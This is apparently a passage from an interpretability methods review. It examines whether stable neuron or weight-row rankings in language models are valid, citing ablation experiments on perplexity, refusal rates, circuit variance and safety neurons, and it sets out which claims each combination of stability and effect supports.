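A bootstrap measures how much a list of neurons depends on the calibration prompts, but not whether those neurons matter to the task. Eswar and colleagues found that the most reproducible rankings in their experiment were the worst at separating important components from unimportant ones. They ranked weight rows, so their figures do not transfer to feed-forward neurons, but the reasoning does.

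### Reproducible and wrong

The team ranked all 1.38 million weight rows of Llama-3.1-8B in a single list with several selectors, using 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples of Wikipedia text. To measure stability, they compared the ranking from 8 samples with the one from 128. To test validity, they zeroed the 30% of rows ranked least important and measured perplexity, as described earlier. A good selector keeps perplexity close to the undamaged model's 10.6.

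| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 against 128 samples | Jaccard index of the bottom 30% | Perplexity after zeroing the bottom 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and activation together | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| LRP and integrated gradients, ranks averaged | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

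Cuts based on the two most stable rankings destroyed the model's ability to predict text. After the cut chosen by mean activation, its predictions were about as bad as uniform guessing over its vocabulary. LRP gave the least stable ranking, but the model's perplexity after the LRP cut was about 170 times lower. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.995 and a perplexity of 65,913 for mean activation, against 0.959 and 724 for LRP. Less stable rankings were not always less damaging, since integrated gradients was both more stable than LRP and less damaging.

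A score can be reproducible and wrong because it has two sources of error, and resampling tests only one. Write a neuron's score on calibration sample s as

score(s) = b + e(s)

A neuron's measured score is b + e(s), where b is the score the selector would give it with unlimited prompts and e(s) is the error from using only the prompt sample s. A ranking is stable when neurons differ much more in b than in e(s). It is valid when ablating neurons with higher b does more damage. Drawing new prompts changes e(s) but not b, so resampling cannot show whether b measures the wrong thing.

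Suppose neuron A outputs about 3.0 on every prompt and neuron B about 0.2, each varying by a tenth of its value. Ranking by mean activation puts A above B in every resample. But if A's output has almost no influence on later layers and B's has a lot, that order is wrong every time. Eswar and colleagues also ranked rows by the average size of their weights, which uses no data, so the list is the same for any prompts and the Jaccard index is exactly 1. Zeroing the bottom 30% of that list gave a perplexity of 1.05 million.

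Mean activation may do especially badly here because the team ranked rows from different matrices together. Some matrices add their outputs to the signal passed to all later layers. These outputs can be small in any one layer and still be essential, but a ranking by size would put rows with small outputs near the bottom. The team found that many of the rows that matter most for ordinary text are in a matrix of this kind. Ranking only feed-forward neurons avoids this problem, so mean activation could do better there, though it still wouldn't measure what later layers do with a neuron's output.

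### Nested samples and a very large cut

The 8 samples were part of the 128, and the previous section showed that nested subsets make a ranking look more stable than it is. Here the comparison has noise of 0.34σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a row's score across samples. Two separate sets of 8 would give 0.50σ, so the table overstates how reproducible an 8-sample ranking is. But two separate sets of 128 would give only 0.125σ, so the table understates the stability of the 128-sample rankings the team used for the cut.

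Nesting is unlikely to explain why mean activation is so much more stable than LRP, because every selector used the same subsets. The team also compared rankings from two collections of text that share no samples, and the selectors had the same order of stability. The rank correlation was 0.993 for mean activation, 0.970 for integrated gradients and 0.923 for LRP.

The size of the cut is a more serious limitation. The team zeroed 30% of the rows, about 413,000, while Han and colleagues ablated 0.1% of neurons. The team also tried smaller cuts. The table shows perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows, with two random-mask averages for comparison.

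| Model (undamaged perplexity) | Rows zeroed | Mean activation | LRP | Integrated gradients | Random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (10.6) | 5% | 4,175 | 71 | 13 | 101 and 5,647 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 8,689 | 219 | 18 | 22,600 and 40,100 |
| Qwen3-8B (18.6) | 5% | 304 | 20 | 22 | 35 and 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10% | 18,600 | 40 | 33 | 373 and 3,240 |
| Gemma-3-12B (19.0) | 5% | 19 | 26 | 45 | 35 and 44 |
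| Gemma-3-12B | 10% | 19 | 36 | 57 | 204 and 1,567 |

Mean activation still fails at 5% on Llama and Qwen, and on Qwen it does worse than random masks. On Gemma, zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity unchanged, while zeroing 10% by either attribution method raised it somewhat. This is probably because about a tenth of Gemma's rows output almost nothing on ordinary text. At 15%, perplexity was 680 with mean activation and about 70 with either attribution method. The team did not measure stability on Gemma.

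The 30% test also concerns the bottom of the ranking, whereas a neuron ablation removes the top. Zeroing the top 5% of Llama's rows did as much damage when they were ranked by mean activation (perplexity 715,000) as when they were ranked by LRP (611,000) or integrated gradients (653,000). So very active rows matter to the model, which is consistent with Ji and colleagues' findings on keystone neurons, but they need not matter to the task under study. In the refusal experiment, for instance, zeroing them lowered the refusal rate.

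One stable ranking that fails is enough to prove that stability does not guarantee validity, but five selectors on two models are too few to show that stable rankings are usually worse.

### Different rows, same effect

A selector can also produce lists that hardly overlap and still have a real effect. In the refusal experiment, Eswar and colleagues ranked rows with both LRP and integrated gradients and compared the top 1% of each ranking. Across four models and five kinds of request, the Jaccard index was between 0.03 and 0.06. An index of that size means that each list shares 6% to 11% of its rows with the other, compared with 1% for two random lists. The paper describes the index as 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100, which understates the share of each list.

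Zeroing the rows selected by either method nevertheless made the models refuse more often. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal rate on hate prompts rose to 84% with integrated gradients and 82% with LRP. On Qwen3-8B, the refusal rate on crime prompts rose from 36% to 97% with one method and 91% with the other.

Two selectors can choose mostly different neurons and both beat the random masks when many neurons each make a small contribution. Suppose 5,000 of a model's 100,000 neurons contribute equally to arithmetic, and losing any 500 of them lowers accuracy by 30 points. A random mask of 500 neurons contains about 25 of these and does little harm. Two selectors that each find 500 of the 5,000 will share about 50, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.05. Both of their masks still lower accuracy by 30 points, far more than the random masks do.

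The refusal results fit this account but leave other explanations open. The shared tenth of the rows might cause most of the change in refusals. Zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the rest, would test this. The masks that gave the best results also differ from the lists that the team compared. On hate prompts for Llama, these masks covered 2% of rows for LRP and 0.5% for integrated gradients. Both masks made the model more cautious in general, and there may be many ways to do that. They raised its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound dangerous from about 30% to about 80%.

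Given this result, evidence that ablating a set of neurons works is not enough to claim that "these are the neurons" for a behaviour. Eswar and colleagues accordingly claim that zeroing the rows they selected is enough to produce refusals, but not that only these rows would work or that they are the mechanism that determines whether the model refuses.

An experimenter who wants to make the stronger claim can check whether a different set of neurons has a similar effect. In the invented example, they would remove the 500 selected neurons from the pool, run the selector again, and ablate the 500 it picks next. If arithmetic performance falls by 28 points instead of 30, another set has nearly the same effect as the original. If it falls by 3, the original neurons are hard to replace, at least with others the selector can find.

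### New text, new wording, new definitions

The bootstrap draws every resample from the same calibration prompts, so it cannot show what happens when the kind of prompt changes. Eswar and colleagues tested this by ranking Llama's rows on 128 samples of C4, a collection of web pages, instead of Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in both cases.

| Selector | Jaccard index of the bottom 30%, Wikipedia against C4 | Perplexity, ranked on Wikipedia | Perplexity, ranked on C4 |
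|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.65 | 830 | 732 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 98 | 206 |
| Mean activation | 0.94 | 139,874 | 264,304 |

Some of this change is ordinary sampling noise. Judging by the team's results for nested subsets, two separate sets of 128 Wikipedia samples would give LRP an index of about 0.8, so the change of corpus accounts for the rest of the fall to 0.65. LRP's perplexity barely moved, though, and it had already varied between 782 and 1,092 as the team changed the number of Wikipedia samples. For integrated gradients, perplexity had stayed between 98 and 125, so the worse figure of 206 probably does come from ranking on a different kind of text.

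Rewording the prompts can matter even more. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes resampling variance, which comes from drawing new prompts of the same kind, from rephrasing variance, which comes from expressing the same task in different words. The paper studies circuits made of connections, not neurons, on tasks such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

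Wu and colleagues reduced resampling variance by improving the score. Integrated gradients changes the input in small steps from an altered prompt to the original one, then multiplies a component's average gradient by the total change in its activation. They instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step and add the results. Suppose an activation rises by 2 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 1, and doesn't change in the second, when the gradient is 0. The model's output rises by 2. Integrated gradients gives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, while the new rule gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Across four sets of 1,000 prompts, circuits found with the new rule overlapped at least as much as those found with integrated gradients and reproduced the full model's behaviour about as well.

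A better score did not remove the variance caused by rephrasing prompts. The team found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Noise in single-prompt scores cannot explain this difference, because it would have reduced the overlap within each group too.

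Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found a mean Jaccard index of 0.80 between circuits for original and paraphrased prompts. They combined scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between prompts. Their paraphrases also may not have crossed the kind of boundary that Wu and colleagues found.

Averaging scores across templates can also make a ranking look stable even though it depends on the mix of templates. Suppose 800 calibration prompts use one template and 200 use another. One group of 500 neurons scores 1 on the first template and 0 on the second, and another group of 500 does the reverse. Their averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first group is the top 500. Across bootstrap samples, the share of prompts from the first template has a standard deviation of only about 1.3 percentage points, so the list never changes. If the proportions were reversed,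 the second group would be the top 500 instead. Experimenters should therefore rank the neurons separately for each template and report how much the top-ranked sets overlap.

The definition of activation is another choice that resampling leaves fixed. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for feed-forward neurons that distinguish false answers from correct ones in four models answering medical questions. They measured a neuron's activation both as the output of the layer's activation function and as the size of the neuron's contribution to the layer's output. The contribution also depends on another input-dependent factor and on the neuron's output weights.

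The two definitions picked almost entirely different neurons. The top 50 had a Jaccard index of 0.01 to 0.04, and the top 500 had 0.05 to 0.08, about three or four times the chance level for layers of 11,008 to 14,336 neurons. Yet classifiers trained on either kind of activation detected false answers almost equally well, with scores that differed by about 0.005 or less on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is probably because the signal is spread across the layer. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a classifier using 500 random neurons scored 0.859, and the best classifier scored 0.863.

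The team also bootstrapped the classifiers' scores and found narrow intervals, such as 0.857 to 0.868 for Llama. These intervals show that detection was measured precisely, but they do not apply to the list of neurons, which changed almost completely when the definition changed.

### New training runs

The hardest test of a list of neurons is to retrain the model and see whether the list changes. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained six small models to recall a code word, using the same architecture but different training seeds. In each model, Xu picked the attention heads whose output became most varied as the model learned the task. In one model, the four chosen heads were all in the first of eight layers. In the other five, they were in the last three layers, and no two lists were the same.

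In each of two models, Xu also ablated the heads chosen in the other. The table shows these results alongside the recall accuracies given earlier for both models.

| Heads ablated | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| Four first-layer heads chosen in A | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| Four late-layer heads chosen in B | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in the last two layers | 84.4% | 51.8% |
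| Four other first-layer heads | 84.7% | not reported |

In the paper's table, ablating model A's heads in model B did as much damage as ablating B's own, which contradicts a figure caption stating that one model's heads have no effect in another. Ablating B's heads in A had no effect, and even ablating all 32 heads in A's last two layers lowered accuracy only to 82.6%.

Xu concludes that both models use the same four first-layer heads and that B also uses late ones. The first claim is doubtful because heads within a layer are interchangeable at the start of training. If the seeds changed the starting weights, head 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in another. If each model had four important heads among the 16 in the first layer, the probability that they would be the same four by chance is 1 in 1,820. Losing any four first-layer heads may damage B, which the missing control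 in the last row of the table would test. The experiment does establish that B needs late heads for the task and A does not.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, reached an apparently opposite result for feed-forward neurons. In each of three models, they ranked neurons by how much safety training changed their activations. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, from the safety-trained model into the earlier version as it generated text. This recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety. Copying the activations of random neurons, matching the number in each layer, had no effect. When the team repeated the training with five different seeds, the lists of top neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

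But all five runs started from the same pretrained model. The team also used a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns only factors that multiply activations in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron therefore had the same original weights in every run, and the runs could differ only in how much they scaled its activation. Xu's models did not start from a shared trained model. That difference is enough to explain most of the contrast, though Xu also studied heads instead of neurons and compared much shorter lists.

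Chen and colleagues conclude that the safety neurons already exist in the pretrained models, and that safety training makes use of them. The high overlap is consistent with this, but it would also arise if any training run of this restricted kind learned similar factors. They note that the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, is unknown. They also did not test models pretrained from different seeds. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1 to 5% of neurons recur across separately trained GPT-2 models, which is a reason to expect little overlap between such models.

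A claim that covers several pretraining runs should therefore be about the selection procedure and its effects. For example, an experimenter could report that in each of six models the selector found 500 neurons whose ablation lowered arithmetic accuracy by 25 to 35 points, and compare the layers containing those neurons.

### Four combinations

An ablation study that tests both stability and effect has four possible outcomes, because the ranking can be stable or unstable and the effect can be above the random range or not. An effect is above the random range if ablating the selected set does more damage than nearly all matched random masks.

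| Ranking | Effect | What the experimenter may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Above the random range | In this model and for this kind of prompt, these neurons matter more than comparable ones, and new prompts of the same kind would pick most of them again |
| Stable | Within the random range | The selector measures a reproducible property of neurons, but there is no evidence that the property matters to the task |
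| Unstable | Above the random range | The selector finds sets that matter, but the individual neurons on any one list may be replaceable |
| Unstable | Within the random range | Nothing about which neurons support the ability |

Chen and colleagues' safety neurons belong in the top row as long as the starting model stays the same. Even then, the claim does not cover uniqueness, which requires a search for a rival set, or selectivity, which requires tests on off-target tasks.

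Two explanations are common when a ranking is stable but ablating its top neurons has no effect. The selector may track something irrelevant, as a ranking by weight size can, or other neurons may compensate for the ablated ones. Ablating larger sets can help distinguish these explanations, because the remaining neurons should eventually be unable to compensate.

If the ranking is unstable but the effect is real, the experimenter should ablate several lists. For example, they could take 20 bootstrap resamples, rank the neurons on each, and ablate each of the 20 top-500 lists. If every list lowers arithmetic by between 25 and 33 points, the effect does not depend on which neurons a particular resample put on the list. Neurons that appear on nearly all 20 lists are the best candidates for a claim about particular neurons, but they need their own ablation test.

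Vankadaru and colleagues' neurons come closest to the bottom row. Besides detecting false answers, the team tried to change them by altering the selected neurons' activations. This changed the models' output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of 16 comparisons across models and datasets was significant after a Holm correction. Some of these tests included fewer than 50 false answers, so they could have missed a modest effect. Such a null result can mean that there were too few test questions or calibration prompts, that the selector was poor, or that no small set of neurons carries the ability.
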